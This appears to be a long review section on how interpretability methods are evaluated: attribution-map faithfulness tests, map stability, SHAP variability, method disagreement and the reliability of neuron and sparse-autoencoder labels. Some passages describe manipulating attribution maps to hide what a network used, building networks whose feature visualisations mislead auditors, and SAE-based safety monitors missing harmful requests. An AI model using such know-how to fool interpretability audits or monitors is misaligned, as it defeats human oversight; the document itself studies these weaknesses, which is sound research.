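ROAR (remove and retrain), a test from 2019, removes the top-ranked pixels from every image in the dataset. It then trains a new network on the altered images, so that the network is familiar with such images, and measures its accuracy. If the map found the important pixels, accuracy should drop.

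This assumes that only the pixels the original network used could solve the task. Suppose a dog's face and its tail each identify the breed, and the original network uses only the face. A perfect map highlights the face, but once the face is removed, the retrained network can learn to use the tail and be just as accurate, so the map gets a bad score. The outline of the removed area can also reveal the correct answer. Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out of their comparison because, they argued, it measures which features are informative in the data, not which ones a particular model uses.

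ROAR's best-known result is that many popular methods do no better than random removal. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) reproduced this result with plain gradients, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. All three methods did worse than random when 90% of the pixels were removed from the images in three collections.

They attribute much of this to negative scores. For example, suppose "tabby" and "tiger cat" are the only classes, and they would be tied without the cat's stripes. If the stripes raise the class score for "tabby" by 1 and the class score for "tiger cat" by 3, they lower the probability of "tabby" from 50% to about 12%. The stripes would therefore get a negative score for "tabby". ROAR removes the highest-scoring pixels first, so it would leave the stripes in the picture, and the new network could still use them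 to recognise tabbies.

One remedy is to rank pixels by absolute value. Another is to keep only the top-ranked pixels and measure how accurate a network retrained on them can be. Integrated Gradients came first on all three collections in this second test. Cai and colleagues also propose a version of the test that is about 100 times faster, which retrains only the network's final layer on a tenth of the training images.

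They applied the faster version to ImageNet and measured the area between two accuracy curves, one for keeping the top-ranked pixels and one for removing them. For Integrated Gradients, the area was 21.5 on a 50-layer convolutional network but only 3.3 on a transformer, where its curves nearly matched those for random removal. One possible cause is cancellation. For the function (x₁ − x₂)² at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0), the gradient is zero all along the path, so both inputs get a score of zero, even though changing either one alone to zero raises the output from 0 to 1.

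Theory predicts that Integrated Gradients should do well, so Cai and colleagues treat its success on the smaller collections as a sign that their test works. That makes the argument partly circular, since the same results can't also be independent evidence for the theory.

### The pointing game

The pointing game scores maps without removing any part of the image. It counts how often a map's brightest point falls inside the object that people have outlined, which measures faithfulness only if the network relies on that object. If a network recognised boats by the water around them, a perfectly faithful map would get a low score.

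Maps can also score well without depending much on the class they are supposed to explain. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, compared maps for the right class with maps for a random other class by structural similarity, where 1 means identical. Guided backpropagation had a similarity of 0.98 on a convolutional network, so its maps hardly depended on the class, but they still hit the object 84% of the time. Guided Grad-CAM had a similarity of 0.86 and hit the object 91% of the time, more often than any other method in the comparison.

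### Detecting AI-made images

The assumption behind the pointing game is especially doubtful for networks that detect AI-made images, because the evidence may be a faint texture spread over the whole picture. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, using a collection of 186,527 product-review photographs and AI-made imitations. They asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence when a marketplace rejects a customer's photo.

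The study tested maps on two detectors. The first had learned to rely heavily on file compression, and it classified 96 of 100 photographs with AI-made edits as real. On those photographs, no map did measurably better than a random one. But the detector already gave almost all of the photographs a low score, so the test had little to measure.

The second detector was trained on real and AI-made images that had gone through the same final compression. Kuturin and colleagues tested 17 maps on 200 edited photographs and 60 fully AI-made images. For each map, they measured how much more the detector's score fell when they blurred the map's highest-ranked regions than when they blurred random ones. This time, 12 maps beat the random map on the edited photographs and 8 did on the AI-made images.

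| Map | Advantage over random, edited photographs (95% interval) | Advantage over random, AI-made images (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 (0.139 to 0.220) | 0.113 (0.062 to 0.155) |
| Attention rollout | 0.159 (0.126 to 0.197) | 0.078 (0.056 to 0.100) |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.119 (0.088 to 0.158) | 0.069 (0.048 to 0.092) |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | 0.006 (−0.034 to 0.053) | −0.042 (−0.077 to −0.011) |
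| Edges of the image | 0.015 (−0.009 to 0.040) | −0.037 (−0.085 to 0.005) |
| Centre of the image | 0.037 (−0.055 to 0.098) | −0.058 (−0.120 to −0.002) |

The early negative result therefore applied to one detector, not to attribution in general. Kuturin and colleagues conclude that the ranking of maps depends on the detector.

The pointing game gave a different order. The edge map, which doesn't use the detector, hit the edited area in 65% of the photographs. Occlusion hit it in 60.5%, the best result among methods that produced usable maps for every photograph.

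Occlusion may lead in the removal test partly because the test fills removed areas with blur, and occlusion also makes its maps by blurring patches. Kuturin and colleagues tried filling with the average colour instead, but only on the first detector. The measured advantage of their own region-based maps changed from negative to positive, which they take as a warning about the protocol. But the intervals for those maps included zero with both fills, so the change could be due to chance.

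Each edited photograph had an unedited original, so a better fill was available in principle. Restoring the original pixels, as in the BackX benchmark, would remove the edit with little damage to the picture. An appendix to the paper describes this as the method used, but the detailed protocol lists blur as the only standard replacement.

### Methods built to suit the score

A method can also score better because it resembles the test. Some recent versions of Integrated Gradients replace the usual black baseline with noise and follow the curved path an image generator takes from that noise to the picture. Kavak and Wachinger examined whether using these paths is worth the extra computation, using three image collections, two classifiers, fifteen methods and nine scores.

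They tested a straight path from random noise, which needs no generator, to separate the baseline's effect from the path's.

| Version of Integrated Gradients | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Black baseline, straight line | 0.264 | 0.277 |
| Generative flow (PixelDiT) | 0.136 | 0.335 |
| One random-noise baseline, straight line | 0.127 | 0.347 |
| Average over 16 random-noise baselines | 0.090 | 0.458 |

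The simple noise baseline did at least as well as the flow on both scores, and averaging over 16 baselines ranked first among all methods on seven of the nine scores. So most of the gain over the black baseline doesn't require a generator.

Some of the improvement may not reflect greater faithfulness either. The removal tests replaced pixels with the average colour of the training images. Noise centred on mid-grey is probably closer to that colour than black is, so the new baseline and the test represent missing pixels in largely similar ways. With a black baseline, a black pixel always gets a score of zero, even if replacing it with the average colour changes the output a lot. Kavak and Wachinger used only one fill, so we can't tell from their removal scores how much this matters. But the noise baselines also made the maps depend more on the class, which is a separate sign of improvement.

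Schinagl and colleagues optimised the scores directly by training a network to produce maps with low deletion and high insertion scores. They used a smooth approximation of the sorting step so that they could calculate gradients. During training they ranked regions instead of single pixels and varied the grid, partly to keep the network from exploiting pixel-level artefacts. Because the network was trained on these scores, good scores for its maps show that the training worked but are not independent evidence of faithfulness.

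### How far do the scores agree?

If all the scores measured faithfulness, they should mostly agree. Gevaert and colleagues calculated more than a dozen scores on eight image collections, from small handwritten digits to large photographs, and found that most pairs correlated only weakly.

Changing the fill mattered less than changing the score. On ImageNet, versions of the same score with different fills had correlations of 0.54 to 0.92. Gevaert and colleagues calculated these correlations for each attribution method and then averaged them. If a different fill lowered every score for one method by the same amount, the correlation would still be perfect, although the method's rank could change. The correlations therefore don't necessarily conflict with the results for the adversarial fill.

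The largest comparison is LATEC, which Klein, Lüth and colleagues introduced in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024). It covers 7,560 combinations of method, score, network and dataset, using 17 attribution methods and 20 scores, 11 of them intended to measure faithfulness. The data are images, three-dimensional scans and point clouds.

Klein and colleagues tested whether a method's ranks varied less across the faithfulness scores than random ranks would. For images, the ranks varied significantly less in 44% of cases on average, at the 10% level. They did so in every case for Expected Gradients, which averages Integrated Gradients over several baselines, and in none for occlusion. With only 11 ranks each, the tests probably missed some real agreement between scores. Still, one attention-based method ranked first of 17 on three scores and 16th or 17th on three others.

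The results for class activation maps suggest one reason. Grad-CAM and two related methods took the top three places on a score that removes whole segments of the image, but came 12th to 14th on ordinary deletion. Gevaert and colleagues also found that coarse and fine maps did well on different scores, and suggest that the two kinds may need different tests.

The two studies seem to disagree about whether rankings carry over to new data. Gevaert and colleagues found that rankings vary strongly between datasets. For example, DeepSHAP did better than DeepLIFT, which takes less compute, on 60–80% of ImageNet pictures by most scores, but worse on most handwritten digits by almost all scores. Klein and colleagues found that rankings usually carry over between datasets and networks, with exceptions such as class activation maps.

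The choice of datasets explains much of the conflict. Klein and colleagues looked for differences within one type of input, and added that the data must not be too dissimilar. They saw large differences between photographs, scans and point clouds. Gevaert and colleagues found fewer differences among their three collections of large photographs. A ranking from ImageNet, unlike one from handwritten digits, may therefore be a reasonable starting point for other photographs.

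### Testing a score

One way to test a score is to give it maps known to be uninformative. Hsieh and colleagues used random maps, removing the top-ranked features first in one run and the bottom-ranked features first in another. The gap between the two accuracy curves should average zero, and it was generally closest to zero with their adversarial fill.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test can show that a score is noisy but not that a fill is biased. In a random ranking, the top k features and the bottom k features are both random sets of k features, so the two curves have the same average with any fill, however much damage it does. Any gap between them comes from chance, although dividing by a small total drop in accuracy could magnify it.

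Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two orders of removal ranked the attribution methods similarly. The adversarial fill gave the most consistent rankings in 30 of 48 settings, compared with 10 for interpolation and 8 for zeros. For images alone, the adversarial fill was most consistent in 5 settings and interpolation in 4. They caution that a fill can produce consistent rankings simply because it leaves useful information in the image.

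Maps of edges or of the image's centre are a harder test for a score than random maps, because they look plausible without depending on the network. The pointing game failed this test on the edited photographs. Planted features allow a more direct check, since a good score should rank a map of the planted feature above a map of something irrelevant.

### What a deletion score supports

Despite these problems, many attribution methods find pixels that matter more than random ones. Gevaert and colleagues compared each method with a random map on 256 correctly classified images per dataset, using paired tests corrected for the number of methods. Most methods were significantly better than random on nearly all the scores for handwritten digits, and several were on every score for photographs of street numbers. Kuturin and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison on object recognition in which several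 methods beat a random baseline after correction for multiple tests.

Random maps are a weak baseline, and Gevaert and colleagues suggest edge detectors as a stronger one. But these results would be hard to explain if maps contained no information about what the network uses.

Suppose one method has an average deletion score of 0.20 and another 0.30 on the same 1,000 photographs, with a grey fill, and the difference is statistically significant. Then, for photographs like these, greying out the first method's highest-ranked pixels lowers this network's output faster, on average, than greying out the second method's. If the order stays the same with several realistic fills, it becomes more likely that the first method is better at finding pixels the network depends on.

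The deletion score doesn't measure what share of the highlighted pixels are wrong. If removing the top 50 pixels brings the probability down to its lowest level and it stays there as more are removed, the order of the remaining pixels doesn't affect the score. A map that highlights only those 50 pixels can then have the same score as one that highlights 450 more, even if the extra 450 are irrelevant.

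## Do repeated runs and different methods give the same map?

Researchers can rarely check whether a map of a real photograph is right, but they can easily check whether they get the same map twice. Statisticians call the first property validity and the second reliability. A method can be reliable without being valid, as a program that coloured the centre of every picture red would be. Guided backpropagation can have the same problem, since Adebayo and colleagues got almost the same map of a bone X-ray from a trained network and from one with random weights.

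A map can also be valid but unreliable. If a tiny change to a scan changes which pixels the output depends on, a correct map has to change too. The meaning of a stability score therefore depends on whether the experimenter varied the image, the network, the random sample or the method.

### Disturbing the picture

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, altered about 70,000 pictures in ways that cameras and software often do. They rotated each picture by 15 degrees, shifted it 20 pixels sideways, made it 1.5 times as bright, added random noise or compressed it heavily as a JPEG. They then compared the maps from before and after the change, using four networks and four methods: Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the input.

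They kept a pair of pictures only if the network's top answer was the same for both. If the answer changes from "gazelle" to "impala", the second map explains a different class score, so it should look different. In some settings this filter removed 99% of the pairs, so without it the test would mostly have measured changes in the answer. The filter is still fairly loose, because a pair with the same top answer passes even if the network's confidence falls from 95% to 40%.

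Two of their three measures, structural similarity (SSIM) and rank correlation, also appeared in the tests with random weights. The third compares the positions of the 100 highest scores in each map, dividing the number of positions that appear in both lists by the number that appear in either. Each map has 150,528 scores, three per pixel. The table gives the averages for ImageNet, with the rank correlations converted back to the usual scale, where 0 means no correlation.

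| Method | SSIM | Rank correlation | Overlap of the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.06 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| LIME | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

An overlap of 0.06 corresponds to about 11 shared scores out of 100, and 0.31 to about 48. Grad-CAM ranked first and LIME last on all three image collections when the three measures were averaged. LIME cuts each disturbed picture into new patches, which probably explains some of its low SSIM.

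Grad-CAM leads partly because its maps are coarse. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did not rotate or shift the maps back before comparing them, so even a perfect map that moved with the animal would lose points. On the convolutional networks, one cell of the Grad-CAM grid covers 32 pixels, so a shift of 20 pixels moves the map by less than a cell. The same shift completely misaligns a map with a separate score for every pixel. They also found that rotation and shifting alter maps more than changes in brightness or noise do, but without realignment one would expect this even from faithful maps.

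The ImageNet results are the most relevant. For another collection, COCO, the networks had a new, untrained final layer, so their "answers" were arbitrary. The paper also gives conflicting figures for how many pairs survived the filter. The highest survival rates for the five disturbances, on any network and collection, average 41%, yet the reported average for ImageNet alone is 63%, so it is unclear how much data some of the scores are based on.

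### New maps for unchanged predictions

A map can change while the network's prediction stays the same. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) randomly raised or lowered every pixel value in 512 ImageNet photographs by 8, on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The maps' overall shape changed little, but on average less than 30% of their top 1,000 pixels remained in the top 1,000. Deliberately chosen changes altered the maps far more. In a photograph of a trailer truck, such changes moved the highlighting to a cloud above the truck, but the network still classified the photograph as "trailer truck".

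Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, could produce almost any map they liked. They searched for an altered image x′ that minimised

‖h(x′) − target map‖² + γ‖g(x′) − g(x)‖²

where h gives the map, g gives the network's outputs and γ sets how much weight to put on keeping the outputs the same. This worked for six methods, including Integrated Gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation. A photograph of a dog got the map of a cat, with a barely visible change to the photograph. Every picture in the main experiment, 100 for each method, kept its classification. A map is thus poor protection against someone who controls the image and wants to hide what the network used.

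Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, changed maps without meaningfully changing the picture. They subtracted 1 from every pixel value and adjusted the first layer's constants to compensate, so the original and adjusted networks had identical weights and predictions. For example, a network with one input that computes 2x at x = 0.5 becomes one that computes 2x + 2 at x = −0.5. Both have an output of 1 and a gradient of 2, but gradient times input changes from 1 to −1. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zero changes in the same way. With a black baseline, which is 0 in the first version and −1 in the second, it gives 1 both times.

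The fault comes from treating zero as "absent" regardless of what it represents, which in the shifted version is white. Setting the baseline to black solves the problem for this shift, but Kindermans and colleagues showed that this fix can also fail. They added a faint drawing of a cat to every input and again adjusted the network to compensate, and the cat appeared in the map of a handwritten digit.

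### Curvature and smoothing

A small change to an image can transform its gradient map without affecting the prediction. If the model's output is the height of a hillside, images with the same output lie along a contour line, and the gradient points straight uphill, at right angles to that line. Where the line bends sharply, a short walk along it changes the uphill direction but not the height.

A ReLU network can easily contain such a bend. For example, the function f(x₁, x₂) = max(x₁, x₂) equals x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Its gradient is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99) and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). The output is 1.00 at both points, but all the credit moves from x₁ to x₂. Dombrowski and colleagues proved that, for a smooth network, the direction of the gradient changes by at most the largest curvature multiplied by the distance travelled along the contour. There is no such limit at a ReLU's kink. Images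 also have so many pixels that imperceptible changes to each can add up to a large distance.

Smoothing rounds off the kinks. Dombrowski and colleagues replace each ReLU, only while making the map, with

softplus(x) = (1/β) · log(1 + e^(βx))

and found that a β of about 1 works well. In the example, both points then have a gradient of about (0.50, 0.50). SmoothGrad has a similar effect but typically needs 10 to 50 passes through the network instead of one. Both methods made manipulation considerably harder, even for an attacker who knew about the smoothing.

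The smoothed map is more stable because it describes a smoother function than the one the network computes. At (1.00, 0.99), lowering x₂ slightly has no effect on the network's output, but the smoothed map gives x₂ half the credit. Someone interested in larger changes to the input may still prefer the smoothed map. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* acknowledges that it is unknown whether the noise that smoothing removes reflects real features of the model. Smoothing also can't correct for a badly chosen baseline. When Kindermans and colleagues applied SmoothGrad to gradient times input, the maps still changed with the shift.

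Changing the network may be a better way to get consistent maps. *SAM* (2020) examined maps made by searching for a mask that hides the object from the network. When the search started from different random masks, the resulting maps were more similar for networks trained to resist adversarial inputs than for ordinary networks.

Ghorbani and colleagues point out that the gradient maps are still correct, since each one accurately gives the network's sensitivity at its own input. This is a good defence of the method, but it doesn't justify the usual caption, "the network relied on this region", because a doctor who reads that will expect it to hold for a practically identical scan.

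### Retraining

Retraining the same design with another random seed gives a different network with about the same accuracy. In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the order of the training examples or dropout (randomly switching off units during training). On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy within a pool was only about 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points. They then compared the maps of pairs of networks that gave the same answer for the same input.

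Equally accurate networks could have different top-scoring features. On tabular data, changing the starting weights generally produced the least overlap between these features, while on images the source of randomness mattered less.

With very little data, the overlap between training runs can fall to about chance level. *What makes vertical federated learning work with thirteen samples?* (2026) used gradients to select features linked to heat stress in corals. On an index where 0 is the overlap expected from random selection and 1 means identical selections, the overlap between training seeds was 0.00 to 0.06. Selections made with the same starting weights but different training samples overlapped more, at 0.13 to 0.30. An ordinary t-test scored 1.00 across seeds because it doesn't use a seed, so its score is not evidence that it picked the right features.

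Equally good networks can rely on different features, so this kind of variation isn't necessarily an error in the maps. But it undermines any claim that goes beyond the particular network, such as the claim that a highlighted gene matters in the disease.

### Running SHAP again

If the map changes while the network and the input stay the same, the method caused the change. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on each prediction, each time drawing 100 new rows of data to supply values for absent features. On a credit dataset with 45,000 people and 10 features, the most important feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs for a transformer network. On two datasets with fewer than 1,000 people, the feature that most often ranked first did so in about 96–97% of runs. With 10 features there are only 1,024 sets of features, few enough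 for the program to evaluate them all, so the choice of rows probably caused most of the variation.

The scores themselves changed very little. Almost none of the comparisons exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues had set for the distance between lists of scores. But when several features have nearly equal scores, a tiny change is enough to reorder them, and people mostly read the order. Rankings could be unstable even when the prediction was confident.

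One popular remedy is to summarise the data with cluster centres (the K-means method) instead of random rows, which makes repeated runs agree much better. Hwang and colleagues compared the results with SHAP scores based on all the training data. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from this reference by more than the threshold in 89% of comparisons with cluster centres, against 6% with random rows. The clusters represent a different population, so they change what "absent" means. Anyone who wanted scores relative to the real applicants would therefore get consistent but wrong scores.

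### The disagreement problem

Different methods often explain the same prediction differently. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often seen methods disagree. The paper uses the interviews to define six measures of agreement. In the table, one method ranks a loan applicant's features as income (+), debt (−), age (+), savings (+), and another as income (−), savings (+), debt (−), age (+), where the signs show the direction of each feature's effect.

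| Measure | What it counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Features in both top threes | 0.67 |
| Rank agreement | The same, in the same position | 0.33 |
| Sign agreement | The same, with the same sign | 0.33 |
| Signed rank agreement | The same, in the same position and with the same sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Similarity of the full rankings | 0.40 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of features in the same order | 0.67 |

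Krishna and colleagues applied the measures to LIME, KernelSHAP, plain gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. The tasks were predicting a defendant's risk score from 7 features, predicting credit risk from 20, sorting news by topic and classifying photographs. The researchers increased the number of samples until the results settled (e.g. 3,000 for LIME on tabular data), so sampling noise can't explain much of the disagreement.

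On the defendants' data, plain gradients agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two pairs disagreed strongly with each other. On news text, two methods usually gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored the same large patches, and 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels. Scoring patches may well make agreement easier, but this comparison doesn't isolate that effect because the methods also differ.

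In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations. When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time and gradient times input 7.0% of the time when each was on offer. About a third of the reasons they gave were about a method's theory or publication date, and another third were about which explanation better matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky, because an explanation that exposes a fault in the model will often look wrong. The paper's widely quoted figure, that 86% resolve disagreements arbitrarily or don't know how, comes from 12 of 14 people.

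### Must the methods agree?

Sarpong and Commey reply that the question of which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed, because the methods make different choices about references, paths and absent features. The linear model f = 3x₁ + x₂ supports their view. At (1, 5), its gradient is (3, 1) and its gradient times input is (3, 5). These rank the features in opposite orders, but both are right, because the gradient gives the effect of raising each feature by one unit and gradient times input gives each feature's contribution relative to zero.

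This reply explains much of the disagreement that Krishna and colleagues found, but some of it is still a problem. Two runs of KernelSHAP with the same settings estimate the same quantity, so if they differ, at least one is inaccurate. A user also normally has one question, and a method that answers a different one gives them the wrong map. Contributions relative to zero are the wrong map for the loan applicant asking about a slightly higher income, even if they are well defined.

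Agreement between methods is also weak evidence, because methods can share a fault. For example, Integrated Gradients and gradient times input can both miss black pixels. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) trains networks so that explanation methods agree, making the amount of disagreement a "controllable model parameter". This may produce simpler networks, but agreement that results from such training isn't independent confirmation.

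### When averaging helps

Averaging works when the maps are noisy estimates of the same quantity. If SHAP evaluates every set of features, the average of five runs with 100 random rows each exactly equals the result of one run with all 500 rows. If the errors are independent, averaging five runs cuts the typical error by a little more than half. Averaging five K-means runs would not remove the bias they share.

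Averaging different methods is harder to justify. The mean of (3, 1) and (3, 5) is (3, 3), which gives neither the effect of a one-unit change nor the contribution relative to zero. Readers could also mistake it for a finding that the two features matter equally.

Averaging maps over retrained networks makes sense for claims about the task, but not for claims about a specific network, such as the one a hospital uses. If half the networks rely on a dog's face and half on its tail, the average highlights both, even though no network uses both. Pooling over many images can also give steadier results than any single map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) looked for shortcuts by correlating how maps from different networks rank the regions of an image. Most of these correlations were highly stable across training seeds, even though individual maps can vary.

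## How valid are pictures of what a unit responds to?

An attribution map concerns one output for one input, but people use pictures of single units to support a more general claim, such as "this unit detects rivers". That claim is true only if the unit is active for rivers and little else, and the rest of the network uses its activation as a sign of rivers. Examples that strongly activate the unit are weak evidence that it responds only to rivers, and no evidence about how the network uses it.

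### Top-activating examples

Suppose a unit in a language model is active on 1,000 words of a text, and 300 of those words are names of rivers. If the river names cause the highest activations, a display of the top 20 examples will contain only river names, and most people would label the unit "names of rivers". Yet 70% of the words that activate it are something else. The display is accurate, but it covers only the top 2% of the unit's activations.

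The examples also depend on which texts the program searched. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) ran about 625,000 sentences from four collections through the same BERT model. They looked at the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in a random sample from the final layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences from a collection of Quora questions asked about the meaning of songs. In a set of Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with the date of an event, and in a collection of novels, they described people taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase.

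Annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or chosen at random. Some of the sets came from random directions, which are randomly weighted mixtures of all the neurons.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
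| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

Training would not be expected to give a random direction a meaning, but the sentences that activated one most strongly looked as meaningful as those that most strongly activated a neuron. Each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Similar sentences lie close together, so the ones furthest out in any direction are often neighbours that share a topic. Each collection of sentences also occupies its own region and has different sentences at its edge. Some patterns may have come from the annotators, since one annotator found about 0.6 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

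Neuron activations were still consistently related to the frequency of some words. For 0.8% of pairings between a neuron and a common word, the word became steadily more frequent as the neuron's activation rose in all four collections, and for another 0.8% it became steadily rarer. That is far more than chance would produce, but a list of ten extreme sentences is a poor way to find such relationships.

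Sampling from the whole range of activations helps. For instance, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) bases each label on up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the range. Such sampling would probably have revealed the other words in the river example, but it can't show what the unit does on texts outside the collection.

### Synthetic images

A program can also manufacture an image that excites a unit, which avoids the dependence on a dataset. But the search can end at a picture unlike anything the network normally processes, and the unit may behave differently there. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks that exploit this. They start with a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to doughnuts and a small classifier E, which outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images. Their new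 unit can be written as

A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large constant. Take k = 100, D = 2 and F = 5. For a photograph, E is 1, so the first term is zero and A equals F, which is 5. For a synthetic image, E is 0, so the second term is zero and A equals D, which is 2. The unit responds to feathers in photographs, but a search for the image that excites it most will produce a doughnut.

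Geirhos and colleagues did this to every unit in the last layer of an image classifier, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a second network, they added units that were inactive for natural images but active for synthetic images that strongly excite a unit. All 512 units in one layer then had nearly identical pictures, and the network's accuracy didn't change. A company could in principle use such tricks to mislead a regulator who audits its network with these pictures.

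The more important experiment used an unaltered network, since most networks have not been sabotaged. If a synthetic "cat" image shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations produced by synthetic images and photographs in each layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 for the first two thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

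The pictures do excite their units, because the search ensures it, but largely by a different route than photographs do. The experiment tested only one way of making the pictures, and only on last-layer units, so other methods might do better.

A synthetic image also shows only where a unit's activation is highest, which reveals little about its activation elsewhere. Better image quality can't remove this limit. For example, suppose two units add up the same two inputs, each between 0 and 1, with different positive weights. Both units are most active when both inputs are 1, so they would have the same synthetic image, but they can respond differently to other inputs.

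| Unit | Lowest, at (0, 0) | Highest, at (1, 1) | At (1, 0) | At (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

One input activates both units most and another activates both least, and the two units have equal activations at each of these inputs. But the first unit responds mainly to x₁ and the second mainly to x₂.

Geirhos and colleagues prove a general version of this. Anyone who knows a unit's highest and lowest activations can guess the midpoint for every other input and be wrong by at most half the range. For neural networks in general, no method that uses the images producing those two activations can guarantee a smaller error, or even guarantee telling whether a new input's activation is closer to the highest or the lowest. Like Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem about attributions, this is a worst-case result, so it doesn't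 show what share of real units have misleading pictures.

### The precision and recall of a label

If a unit has a written label, one can measure how often the label is wrong. Suppose the million-word text contains 500 river names, and 300 of them activate the unit. Precision is the share of words fitting the label that activate the unit, here 300 out of 500. Recall is the share of words activating the unit that fit the label, here 300 out of 1,000. The table adds two broader labels with invented counts.

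| Label | Words that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of rivers | 500 | 300 | 60% | 30% |
| Names of places | 20,000 | 600 | 3% | 60% |
| Any word | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 100% |

These definitions treat the label as a prediction about the unit. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) instead treats the unit as a detector of the concept, which swaps the names "precision" and "recall". The F1 score combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), so it is the same either way. It is 0.40 for "names of rivers".

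Researchers often check a label by asking people whether it fits the top-activating examples. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, point out that this measures only recall, so a label that is far too broad can get a perfect score. They tested 18 metrics by making correct labels too narrow or too broad and checking whether the score fell. Only five metrics passed both tests, including F1 and the ordinary correlation coefficient.

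The best-known error rates come from *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023). GPT-4 had labelled about 300,000 neurons in an older language model, GPT-2 XL, and each label had a score for how well it predicted activations. Huang and colleagues tested 300 labels from the top-scoring 0.6%. On average, these labels had a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50, so about a third of the phrases that fitted a label failed to activate the neuron, and half of what activated the neuron didn't fit the label. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for a Wednesday but not for a Thursday.

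The original scores missed these errors because they were based on only ten texts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues give the example of a neuron that activates for "2000" but is labelled "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts does, so the error will almost always go unnoticed.

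### Error rates for sparse autoencoders

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. Automatic labels for SAE units get high scores, but the tests are usually easy. In a typical test, a language model is given the label and has to sort 100 texts, 50 that activate the unit and 50 random ones that don't. Suppose the model sorts 90% of each group correctly, and the unit is active in one ordinary text in a thousand. Among 100,000 ordinary texts, the model would correctly pick out 90 of the 100 that activate the unit, but it would also pick out 9,990 that don't. Its precision, the share of its picks that activate the unit, would be under 1%, despite its 90% accuracy on the test.

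Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *SAEVerbalizer* that the labels on Neuronpedia, a public website, vary substantially in reliability. Before training a model on these labels, they had a language model score each one and kept only those that were specific enough and fitted examples with a coherent pattern. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a unit that Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts written to fit that label did not activate the unit, but texts about the programming language Dart did.

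Even when a unit's examples have a clear pattern, the unit can fail to respond to other texts that fit it. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested this without labels by having a language model write new texts similar to a unit's activating examples and counting how many activated the unit. Of 1,347 units with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) responded to half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. The new texts probably did fit the pattern, because people rated 79% of those that failed to activate a unit as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% for real examples themselves.

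These figures may be too favourable, since Tian and colleagues excluded 79% of the units in this SAE, either because they were rarely active or because shortened examples often failed to activate them. Missed cases can matter a great deal in safety work, because a monitor that relies on a unit labelled "harmful requests" will overlook any harmful request that doesn't activate the unit.

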